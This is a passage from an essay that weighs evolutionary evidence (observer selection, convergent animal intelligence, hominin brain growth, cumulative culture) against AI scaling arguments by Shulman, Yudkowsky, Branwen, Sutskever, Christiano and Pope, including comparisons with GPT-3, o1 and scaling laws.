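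Suppose the rooms are planets, and intelligence evolves either on all 1,000 of them or on only one. If you compare yourself only with other evolved observers, self-sampling gives no reason to prefer either possibility. Self-indication favours the possibility that intelligence evolves easily by 1,000 to 1 if each planet with observers has the same number of them. In the extreme case the factor is about $10^{1000}$, which would outweigh any evidence biologists could collect. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that even if the evidence made hard intelligence a trillion trillion times as likely, somebody who accepted self-indication should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not that hard.

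Many people take this as a reason to reject self-indication. Self-indication also implies that if there is any chance of infinitely many observers like us, we should be certain that they exist. Supporters can accept these results, but then evolutionary history hardly affects how likely they think it is that intelligence is extremely hard to evolve. History could still count against intelligence being very easy to evolve, because if intelligence usually evolved early, few observers would find themselves on a planet as old as Earth.

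### How other clever animals help

Under self-sampling, the evidence matters. The most useful evidence comes from *convergent evolution*, the independent evolution of similar traits in separate lineages, because the bias affects only our own ancestry. Crow intelligence is evidence in the same way that sonar in bats and dolphins is, since both evolved outside that ancestry.

Shulman's slides compare one theory on which 1% of planets have sonar with another on which 90% do. Finding sonar on Earth favours the second by 90 to 1. The same reasoning applies to crows. Suppose 90% of civilizations will have clever distant relatives like crows on their planet if it is easy to get from the ancestor of birds and mammals to crow-level intelligence, but only 1% will if it is hard. Finding crows then favours the easy view by 90 to 1, and the bias in our own case doesn't reduce that ratio.

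Elephants, whose last common ancestor with us lived about 100 million years ago, add to the evidence, and octopuses extend it back to the first simple nervous systems. Shulman concludes that reaching this level of intelligence required no hard step much later than the Cambrian.

The conclusion has limits, because crows and octopuses may solve problems in ways that can't be extended to human-level thought. Shulman and Bostrom compare them with chess programs, which beat people at chess using methods that don't carry over to much else. These animals also evolved on the same planet as us. The asteroid that killed off the large dinosaurs may have allowed both large mammals and clever birds to evolve, in which case the birds' success was not independent of ours. Any luck before their last common ancestor with us would also have benefited every lineage.

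### Three readings of the same record

Shulman's slides leave three main ways to explain why several animals are fairly clever but only one has technology:

- Once a simple nervous system exists, human-level intelligence evolves relatively easily.
- Evolution easily reaches the level of a chimpanzee, crow or octopus, but the last stretch to human intelligence is a hard step.
- The remote ancestor of all these animals had an unusually extensible kind of nervous system. Most planets never get one, but observers always find one in their past.

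The first reading fits the scaling argument well. The second contradicts premise 3, at least if the hard step was a change in the brain. On the third, brains scale up easily on Earth, but only because of luck more than half a billion years ago, so the difficult part came long before the first mammals.

We can test the first two by asking how often a clever lineage develops technology. Mussini counts eight clever lineages in the last 100 million years. If they keep appearing at that rate for another billion years, Earth will have had 88 in all. We treat the human lineage as the eighth and assume that the first lineage to develop technology prevents the rest from doing so. The table gives the chance that the eighth lineage is the first to succeed, counting only planets where at least one of the 88 succeeds.

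| Chance that each clever lineage develops technology | Chance that the eighth is the first |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.4% |
| 1 in 8 | 4.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.6% |
| 1 in a million | 1.1% |

If half of all clever lineages developed technology, one of the first seven would almost certainly have done so. If success is extremely rare, it is equally likely to come in any of the 88 lineages, so finding it this early in the series would be a little surprising. A chance of about one in eight fits best, about four times as well as an extremely hard step.

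The result hardly depends on what counts as a clever animal. A looser standard might raise the count so far to 30 lineages, but it would also raise the number still to come, so the best fit would again be favoured by about four to one. The result depends much more on how long Earth stays suitable for large animals. If that is only another 200 million years, the advantage almost disappears.

This is the same evidence as the short interval between early mammals and humans, counted in lineages instead of years, so we shouldn't add it to the odds from Carter's model. It does have a better starting point than the split from chimpanzees, because the other seven lineages also show when fairly clever animals became possible. A moderate form of the first reading, in which technology is uncommon but not extremely rare, remains possible, and so does the second reading.

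*Computation complexity of AGI design* models how a hard last step could have worked. It divides intelligence into an easy module that ordinary selection can improve and a hard one that appears only by luck. Before the lucky event, the easy module works with a crude substitute for the hard module that handles many cases in a narrow field. Afterwards it connects to the hard module itself. Such an event could easily have left no trace in the fossils, because it need not have changed the size of the brain. Shulman and Bostrom infer from Carter's model that at most one hard step took place after the split from chimpanzees. The two-module model fits that limit because it requires only one.

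The third reading is the hardest to test. Early steps leave few traces, and Shulman and Bostrom point out that even the timing might not reveal this one. Suppose nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets, but usually in a form that can't be extended far. If the first form to appear fills all the niches, most planets go no further. The few that start with a form that can be extended further then develop at the normal speed, so their inhabitants see nothing unusual in the timing.

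Some evidence counts against a large role for early luck. Zaremba told Quanta Magazine that the same circuits can be built "from different cell types", which makes it less likely that intelligence depends on one special kind of excitatory neuron. Some biologists also think that comb jellies, a group of soft-bodied sea animals, evolved neurons separately from other animals. If so, neurons were not a unique accident. But comb jellies never evolved intelligence, so they aren't evidence that a second kind of nervous system could be extended as far.

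### Whether culture is the rare part

All three readings treat human-level intelligence as something a brain has. The philosopher Rachell Powell doubts that this is the right way to explain what humans achieved. In *Rachell Powell on Evolutionary Convergence, Morality, and Mind* (2026), an episode of Sean Carroll's Mindscape podcast, she said, "I do not think humans are smarter than, say, dolphins." She thinks the big difference is that people benefit from cumulative culture.

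She also warns against the *bundling fallacy*, treating traits that happened to evolve together as if they would do so anywhere. The film *Arrival*, for instance, gives technological intelligence to creatures with bodies like an octopus's. Some traits in a bundle may evolve repeatedly while others are one-off accidents, so we have to consider each separately. Intelligence includes good memory, tool use and flexible learning, which have all evolved several times, and cumulative culture that leads to technology, which has evolved only once.

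If Powell is right, the second reading is correct about civilizations but may be wrong about brains. The rare event could have been several ordinary conditions occurring together in one species. A species may need to live in groups, live long enough to learn from its elders, have limbs suited to making things, and have a fairly large brain. Octopuses have the limbs, but they live alone and usually die soon after breeding, so they can't teach their young. Dolphins are social and live for decades, but have no hands. According to Shulman and Bostrom, wild crows pass on patterns of tool use, though their tools remain simple.

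Such a combination can be rare even if each part is common. If each of the four conditions holds in one in five clever lineages, independently of the others, all four hold in only one in 625. The chance that any of 88 such lineages has all four is then only 13%. None of this requires an improbable change in the brain. The scaling argument could still hold in this case, because an engineer can supply the missing conditions without waiting for them to coincide.

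But Powell's comparison with dolphins probably goes too far. Researchers have raised chimpanzees in human homes from an early age and taught some of them signs or symbols. The chimpanzees learned a good deal, but none learned to read books or do algebra as human children do. Something about the human brain lets people use the culture around them. The experiments don't show whether that is more of the same tissue or a new ability such as language, so they leave the first two readings open, but they count against the idea that culture alone makes the difference.

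## From larger brains to larger AI models

People were using the evolutionary growth of the human brain to predict the progress of AI well before the first large language models. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky used it to argue that an AI able to improve its own design might do so very quickly. Yudkowsky works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI.

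He thought that brain size explained little of the difference between humans and chimpanzees, and that most of it came from better algorithms, meaning better ways of processing information. Strong selection can change an organ's size quickly, so if a fourfold enlargement of the brain had been enough to turn an australopith into a human, it should have happened much sooner.

He was right that steady selection could have enlarged the brain far sooner. But brains would also have grown slowly if the benefits of extra tissue barely outweighed its drawbacks, as in premise 4 of the scaling argument, and in that case the slow growth isn't evidence about algorithms.

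Yudkowsky also argued from the brain's energy use. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same thinking with 19% of the body's energy instead of 20%. If more thinking would help little, the brain should shrink and the body should use the saved energy elsewhere. Hominin brains grew instead, so he inferred that better algorithms had made additional brain tissue more valuable. This resembles the Jevons paradox in economics, in which more efficient lamps can lead people to buy so much more light that they spend more on it in total.

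The growth suggests that a larger brain became more worthwhile, but better algorithms aren't the only possible reason. Meat and shared childcare would have made a large brain easier to feed, and tools would have made it more useful, even if it worked the same way as before.

Another calculation in the paper gives an upper limit on how much evolution could have redesigned the brain. A mutation with a 3% advantage takes about 875 generations to spread through a population of 500,000. If each improvement is useful only once the previous one is common, at most 320 could have spread in sequence in the 280,000 generations since the split from chimpanzees. Yudkowsky thought this was why human brains still look so much like enlarged chimpanzee brains, despite what he considered large differences in ability.

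### GPT-3 and the rat

Branwen drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same resemblance. His essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* is about GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI announced in May 2020. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, the numbers that a network adjusts in training. That was 117 times as many as its predecessor, GPT-2, but the design was much the same. Yet GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples, which nobody had designed it to do. Branwen wrote that powerful networks might just be weak ones scaled up, much as human brains look like scaled-up primate brains.

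He distinguished two versions of the idea. On the strong version, once researchers have a design that works at any size, more sophisticated behaviour will appear as they enlarge the network and give it more data. On the weak version, which he attributed to the AI company DeepMind, researchers still have to invent the right algorithm for each part of a mammalian brain, but can then scale each one up. Anyone with a rat-level general AI would then only need to scale it up to reach human level.

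The weak version is very close to the five-premise argument, because it treats reaching rat-level intelligence as the difficult part. The strong version, which OpenAI bet on, doesn't require anyone to build a rat-level AI first.

AI research, rather than biology, persuaded Branwen, so the brain comparison in his essay illustrates a view he had already reached. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Gwern*, he says that in the 2000s he thought it ludicrous to expect the right algorithms to turn up once computers were fast enough. He changed his mind gradually as neural networks grew and people kept finding new uses for them, and he treated GPT-3 as the crucial test.

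### Shulman's elephants

In 2021, Shulman and Yudkowsky discussed in writing how well the animal evidence supported scaling. Shulman raised a difficulty for his own side. He asked why elephants and killer whales don't have better brains if brains are so useful, since these animals could easily supply the energy.

An animal without hands benefits less from intelligence, but on the figures below this doesn't explain why elephants and killer whales don't have better brains. Shulman noted that among people the correlation between intelligence and success at work may be above 0.6 for scientists but only about 0.2 for simple manual labour. He guessed that it might be 0.05 to 0.1 for an elephant or a killer whale, which would make intelligence 4 to 10 times less valuable to them than to us. However, an elephant weighs about 40 times as much as a person, and a killer whale over 60 times as much.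 If energy use rises as body mass to the power 3/4, a human brain would use a 16 to 22 times smaller share of their energy than of ours, which is a larger reduction than the one in benefit.

Shulman therefore looked for something that primates and birds have and elephants lack, and suggested densely packed neurons. Dense packing shortens the distance signals have to travel, so a primate may be able to combine information faster than an elephant with a similar number of neurons.

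He also cited a genetic correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and cognitive ability in people. Squaring this gives about 6%, so most of the genetic differences in ability must involve something other than volume. Some of these differences may affect attention, curiosity or the length of childhood, which he compared to the rewards and the amount of experience that developers give an AI model. He leaned towards this account but told Yudkowsky that the explanations were still "not fully satisfying".

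### The inference in 2023

By the time he spoke to Patel two years later, Shulman had a fuller argument, and he was more confident about it:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence by brute-force search, so a search with enough resources can succeed.
2. The human brain is built like other primate brains but has more neurons, which is like having a larger model.
3. Humans take longer to grow up, which is like training the model for longer.
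4. AI models get consistently better when developers increase model size and training, and new abilities keep appearing.
5. Most animals' ways of life kept their brains small, but language and technology made a large brain worthwhile for humans.
6. Developers don't face those limits, so their models should go on improving.

To support step 4, Shulman listed supposed limits of AI that had disappeared as models grew. One was the Winograd schema, a test in which the reader must work out what a pronoun refers to. Another was catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a network to lose old skills when it learns new ones. The Winograd schema is a good example, but forgetting is a weaker one because developers have largely avoided it by fixing a model's weights after training, the practice that Sutton complained about.

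We can check steps 2 and 3 by putting numbers on them. The computation needed to train a language model is roughly proportional to its size multiplied by the amount of data. For an animal, the nearest equivalent is the size of its brain multiplied by the length of its childhood. *The Scaling Hypothesis* uses a formula fitted to language models:

$$L = 2.57 \times C^{-0.048}$$

Here $C$ is the computation used in training, and $L$ is the *loss*, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. The table applies the formula to brains, assuming that rats mature at two months, chimpanzees at 12 years and humans at 20.

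| Comparison | Increase in size | Increase in learning time | Increase in computation | Predicted fall in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee to human | 3.3 times | 1.7 times | 5.6 times | 8% |
| Rat to human | 430 times | 120 times | 52,000 times | 41% |
| GPT-3 to a model with 1,000 times the computation | – | – | 1,000 times | 28% |

If brains followed the same curve as language models, a human would be only slightly better at prediction than a chimpanzee. The increase in computation from chimpanzee to human is also small by the standards of AI. Shulman told Patel that spending on training was doubling about every six months and hardware efficiency about every two years. Together these multiplied the computation used in training by 5.7 each year, an increase equivalent to the step from chimpanzee to human.

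Branwen's essay contains a possible reply, which is that a small average improvement can matter a great deal if it improves rare choices with serious consequences. Almost everyone can pick up a cup or walk down a flight of stairs. People differ mainly in how they handle rare and unfamiliar choices, and a single bad choice can put them in prison or kill them. Branwen suggests that this may be why humans have such large brains, even though chimpanzees manage most ordinary activities about as well with much smaller ones.

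That could be right, and nobody knows whether brains follow the same curve as language models. But the table makes it hard to believe that a larger brain and a longer childhood explain all of the gain in intelligence in the human lineage. Shulman doesn't claim that they do, since he gives language and teaching a large role. In AI terms, language and teaching gave humans much better training data. That weakens the case for expecting a similar leap from AI, because developers already train their models on what people have written.

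### Childhood, evolution and text

One problem with comparing childhood to training is that a child gets far less data than would be best for a language model of similar size. Researchers at DeepMind found in 2022 that, for a fixed amount of computation, a language model does best with about 20 words or word fragments of training text per parameter. This is known as the *Chinchilla* rule, after the model they trained to test it. Shulman remarked that by this rule a human-sized brain should have many millions of years of education.

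The arithmetic supports his claim. The brain has roughly 100 trillion connections between neurons. If each one counts as a parameter, the brain would need 2,000 trillion word fragments under the rule. A person listening to speech at three fragments a second, day and night, would need about 20 million years to hear them all. A 20-year-old has heard at most a millionth of that number.

Shulman concludes that animals are badly undertrained because they can't spend longer learning. But a language model this undertrained would be nearly useless, and 20-year-old humans are capable, so brains must get far more out of each experience than language models do, as Shulman accepts. The rule is also about how to use a fixed amount of computation, whereas an animal has to find food and avoid predators, so there is no reason to expect the rule to apply to brains.

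Perhaps people need so little data because evolution has already done much of the training. If so, training a model should be compared with hundreds of millions of years of evolution plus a childhood. But evolution could only pass on what fits in the genome. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each worth 2 bits, which comes to 750 megabytes, or one bit for every 17,000 connections in the brain. The genes therefore can't specify the connections one by one, but they can specify the general layout, the rules by which connections change, and what an animal finds rewarding. In AI, researchers decide most of these things before training begins.

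Training on text has no close equivalent in an animal's life. According to *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a network first learns which letters are common, then which words exist, and then which words go together. To do better still, it has to keep track of who is alive in a story, or know that ice cream in a freezer won't melt. People worked these things out before they wrote about them, so a language model starts from what other minds have learned.

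The step from rat to human is therefore a poor guide to how much computation an AI needs. Developers may need less computation than evolution did because they can copy its results, though they may need more in areas such as movement, where people have written down little of what they know. The comparison supports the weaker claim that a general learning system can improve a great deal as it gets larger, without a new design at each stage.

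### Sutskever's plot

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who left in 2024 to start another AI company, used brain scaling for a different purpose in a December 2024 talk at NeurIPS, a large AI conference. He predicted the end of *pre-training*, the stage when a model learns from a huge collection of text. In the transcript in *Pre-Training-Is-Dead*, he says that computing power keeps growing but data does not, because "we have but one internet".

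He then showed a plot of brain mass against body mass for various mammals. Both axes were logarithmic, so a power law appears as a straight line whose slope is the exponent. Most mammals lie near one line, while hominins lie along a steeper one. *An observation on self play* reports that he said he had looked for this graph early in his career. According to Maginative's *Ilya Sutskever Signals the End of Current AI Training Methods*, he took the steeper line as a sign that AI might also find a new way to scale.

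The steeper slope is real. *Australopithecus afarensis* weighed about 38 kilograms and had a brain of 446 cc. For a modern human of 70 kilograms with a brain of 1,350 cc, the slope between the two is

$$\frac{\ln(1350/446)}{\ln(70/38)} \approx 1.8$$

compared with about 0.75 for mammals in general. If the modern human weighs 60 kilograms, however, the slope rises to 2.4, and if human ancestors had not grown at all it would be infinite. The steep line means that brains grew much faster than bodies over a few million years. It is not a rule that would tell us how large a brain a heavier hominin should have.

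Whether human brain growth looks exceptional can also depend on whether it is measured relative to body size. *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* cites a 2010 study by Montgomery and colleagues, who found that the increase in human brain mass was exceptional but that its rate relative to body size was not. However, Miller, Barton and Nunn later found that relative brain size had grown faster and faster.

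A bigger problem for the analogy is that neither axis of Sutskever's plot measures ability. An AI scaling law relates the resources developers put into a model to its performance, but the plot relates brain mass to body mass. It shows that hominins' brains made up a larger share of their bodies, which is more like a company spending a larger share of its budget on training than discovering a better way to train. The neuron-packing change in early primates would have been a better example because it altered the number of neurons in a given mass of brain.

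*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* criticises another part of the talk as simplistic. Sutskever recalled arguing ten years earlier that a network with 10 layers could do anything a person can do in a fraction of a second. Neurons fire at most about 100 times a second, so a tenth of a second leaves time for only 10 steps in a row, one for each layer. The argument assumes that an artificial neuron can do whatever a real one can. David Beniaguev and colleagues found in 2021 that an artificial network needed five to eight layers to imitate a single cortical neuron. At that rate, 10 steps would need 50 to 80 layers.

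GPT-3 had 96 layers, so the correction doesn't rule out such tasks. But the brain shows at most that some network can do a task, not that training will find that network.

### Chimpanzees, humans and sudden jumps

The human lineage went from ape-like abilities to spaceflight in a few million years, with most of the visible progress in the last few thousand. Whether we should expect a similar leap from AI depends on what caused the human one. Yudkowsky, Christiano and Pope each explain it differently.

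Yudkowsky thinks humans crossed a threshold. According to a summary by Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who took part in the 2021 discussion recorded in Shulman and Yudkowsky, he believes that rats, dogs and chimpanzees entirely lack some underlying capacity for general thought. On this view, once the capacity appears, it goes straight to human level or beyond. Yudkowsky himself wrote that a chimpanzee-level AI would not be worth much, and that progress would compound very quickly after AI became capable of fully general thought. He therefore expected economic growth to look normal until shortly before AI transformed the world.

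It's less clear where he places the decisive change. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, understood him to mean an innovation, somewhere between dinosaurs and some primate or bird, that let those lineages scale better. She asked why the invention of neural networks, or of the standard method for training them, wouldn't count as the same innovation in AI. If the important innovation came that early in evolution, AI may already have had its equivalent, and further progress could be a matter of steady scaling.

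Paul Christiano, who led research on language model safety at OpenAI, argued in 2018 that evolution had changed what it was selecting for. Chimpanzees are bad at technology largely because making it has hardly ever helped them survive. Once making technology began to help human ancestors, evolution quickly improved the relevant abilities from a very low starting point. AI developers want useful systems from the beginning, so they should get moderately useful ones before extremely useful ones.

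The fossil record gives this some support. Selection on brain size was extremely weak on average, so stronger and steadier selection could have produced much faster change. But developers don't always train for what they want. A language model learns to predict text, and much of its usefulness is a by-product of that. When developers start training directly for a skill, it could improve as abruptly as Christiano thinks human technology did.

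The AI researcher Quintin Pope argued in 2023 that the leap came from cumulative culture. Animals learn constantly, but their genes change only from one generation to the next, and for most of history nearly everything an animal learned was lost when it died. Once humans could pass on enough of what they learned, progress became enormously faster without any great change in the brain. As related evidence, Shulman told Patel that technology seems to have advanced faster in larger connected populations, and that Tasmania's small, isolated population lost some of its fishing techniques.

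According to Pope, AI can't repeat this leap, because training already stores what a model learns and already draws on human culture. He still thought AI progress might speed up suddenly, for example if AI systems began to do much of the research that improves AI. But that would be a new feedback loop, and we can't infer its strength from the history of apes.

Pope's argument has a gap. A deployed model can work out something new in one conversation and lose it when the conversation ends, much as an animal's knowledge dies with the animal. If developers found a good way to let millions of copies keep and combine what they learn, the result might resemble the beginning of culture.

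| | What changed between chimpanzees and humans | What to expect from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | The brain crossed a threshold of general thought | Little economic effect for a long time, then a very fast rise |
| Christiano | Evolution began to select for skills that support technology | Useful but limited systems first, and fairly continuous progress |
| Pope | Learning began to accumulate across generations | No leap of the human kind, but possibly a feedback loop in AI research |

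Yudkowsky had considered the cultural explanation in 2013: perhaps most of the human advantage came from large numbers of people sharing knowledge, a gain that can happen only once. He was willing to believe that humans had crossed thresholds like this, but he doubted that they had crossed all of them, since people still can't copy skills directly from one brain to another or rewrite their own minds. He also pointed out that the printing press brought large gains long after speech and writing, which is odd if communication was a single threshold. These are reasonable grounds for expecting more thresholds, but they don't establish when AI would reach one or how large the gain would be.

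In 2021 Shulman said he would think Yudkowsky was right if AI suddenly got much better at programming or at solving problems from the Putnam, a difficult mathematics competition. The improvement would have to come from a single discovery rather than from larger inputs, and be much bigger than the gains from past inventions. Yudkowsky agreed that this was more likely on his view, but he didn't predict that it would happen within the next three years.

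Something a little like it happened three years later, in September 2024, when OpenAI reported that its model o1 solved 74% of the problems on a qualifying exam for the US Mathematical Olympiad, compared with 12% for GPT-4o, released that May. The main change was that OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason at length before answering. Yudkowsky could cite the size of the jump, but Christiano's explanation fits it at least as well, because developers had started to train models directly to solve problems. The largest gains came in subjects where a computer can check the answer, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published a comparable model within months. Neither fact suggests that one company had crossed a general threshold ahead of everyone else.

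### Size and method in recent AI

The success of o1 also shows that AI models did not improve through size alone. In 2023 Shulman told Patel that the research group Epoch AI estimated that better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given result in less than a year. If that took exactly a year, spending, hardware and algorithms together were equivalent to doubling computation 3.5 times a year, with algorithms contributing one of those doublings. Hominin brains doubled in size less than twice over three million years.

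Comparisons between particular models support the same conclusion. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 took less computation to train than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. Yet GPT-5 scored higher on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single scale. Epoch's explanation was that OpenAI had found extra computation more productive in the later stages of training, including reinforcement learning, than in a larger round of pre-training.

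It is hard to say how much of the progress comes from size and how much from method, because each makes the other more effective. Shulman noted that researchers with more computers can run more experiments and so find better algorithms. Branwen came to the same view. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he describes good ideas from the 1980s that researchers abandoned because they could test them only on a tiny scale.

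Some methods also help large models more than small ones. Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested the main inventions behind the progress of language models between 2012 and 2023, and reported in 2025 that most of them saved little computation in small models. By their estimate, most of the total saving came from the switch to the *transformer*, the design behind GPT-3 and its successors. The transformer's advantage over the older design grows as models get larger.

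The change in how early primates packed their neurons worked in a similar way. Under the original scaling rules, if a rodent brain and a primate brain start out equal, their masses differ about threefold once each has ten times as many neurons, and nearly tenfold once each has a hundred times as many. The change would hardly have mattered in a small animal. Someone comparing a monkey with a human would see only growth, and someone comparing early language models with later transformers might also see only growth, but in both cases the growth depended on an earlier change in design.

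This is a problem for premise 5 of the scaling argument, which says that whoever builds the small version can easily enlarge it. A rat-like AI might scale like a rodent brain. Its builders would then need another invention before a larger version was worth paying for, and they might not be able to tell from the small one whether they needed it.

Sutskever reached a related conclusion in an interview with Patel in November 2025. He called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He thought research now mattered again, because another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but not transform what AI could do. His main complaint was that models generalise much worse than people, who can learn a new skill from far fewer examples.

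He thought evolution might explain the human advantage in vision and movement, which animals have relied on for hundreds of millions of years. It is much less likely to explain the advantage in mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. Because people learn these quickly too, he suspected that the brain has a better way of learning.

If that is so, the scaling argument depends on which animals share it. Rats also learn a good deal from few examples. For instance, they avoid a food for weeks after it has made them ill once. If they learn by the same general method as people, premise 3 could still be true of brains, and AI developers would be missing something that had already evolved in small mammals. But avoiding a food could also be a specialised instinct, and rats have never had to learn abstract subjects such as algebra.
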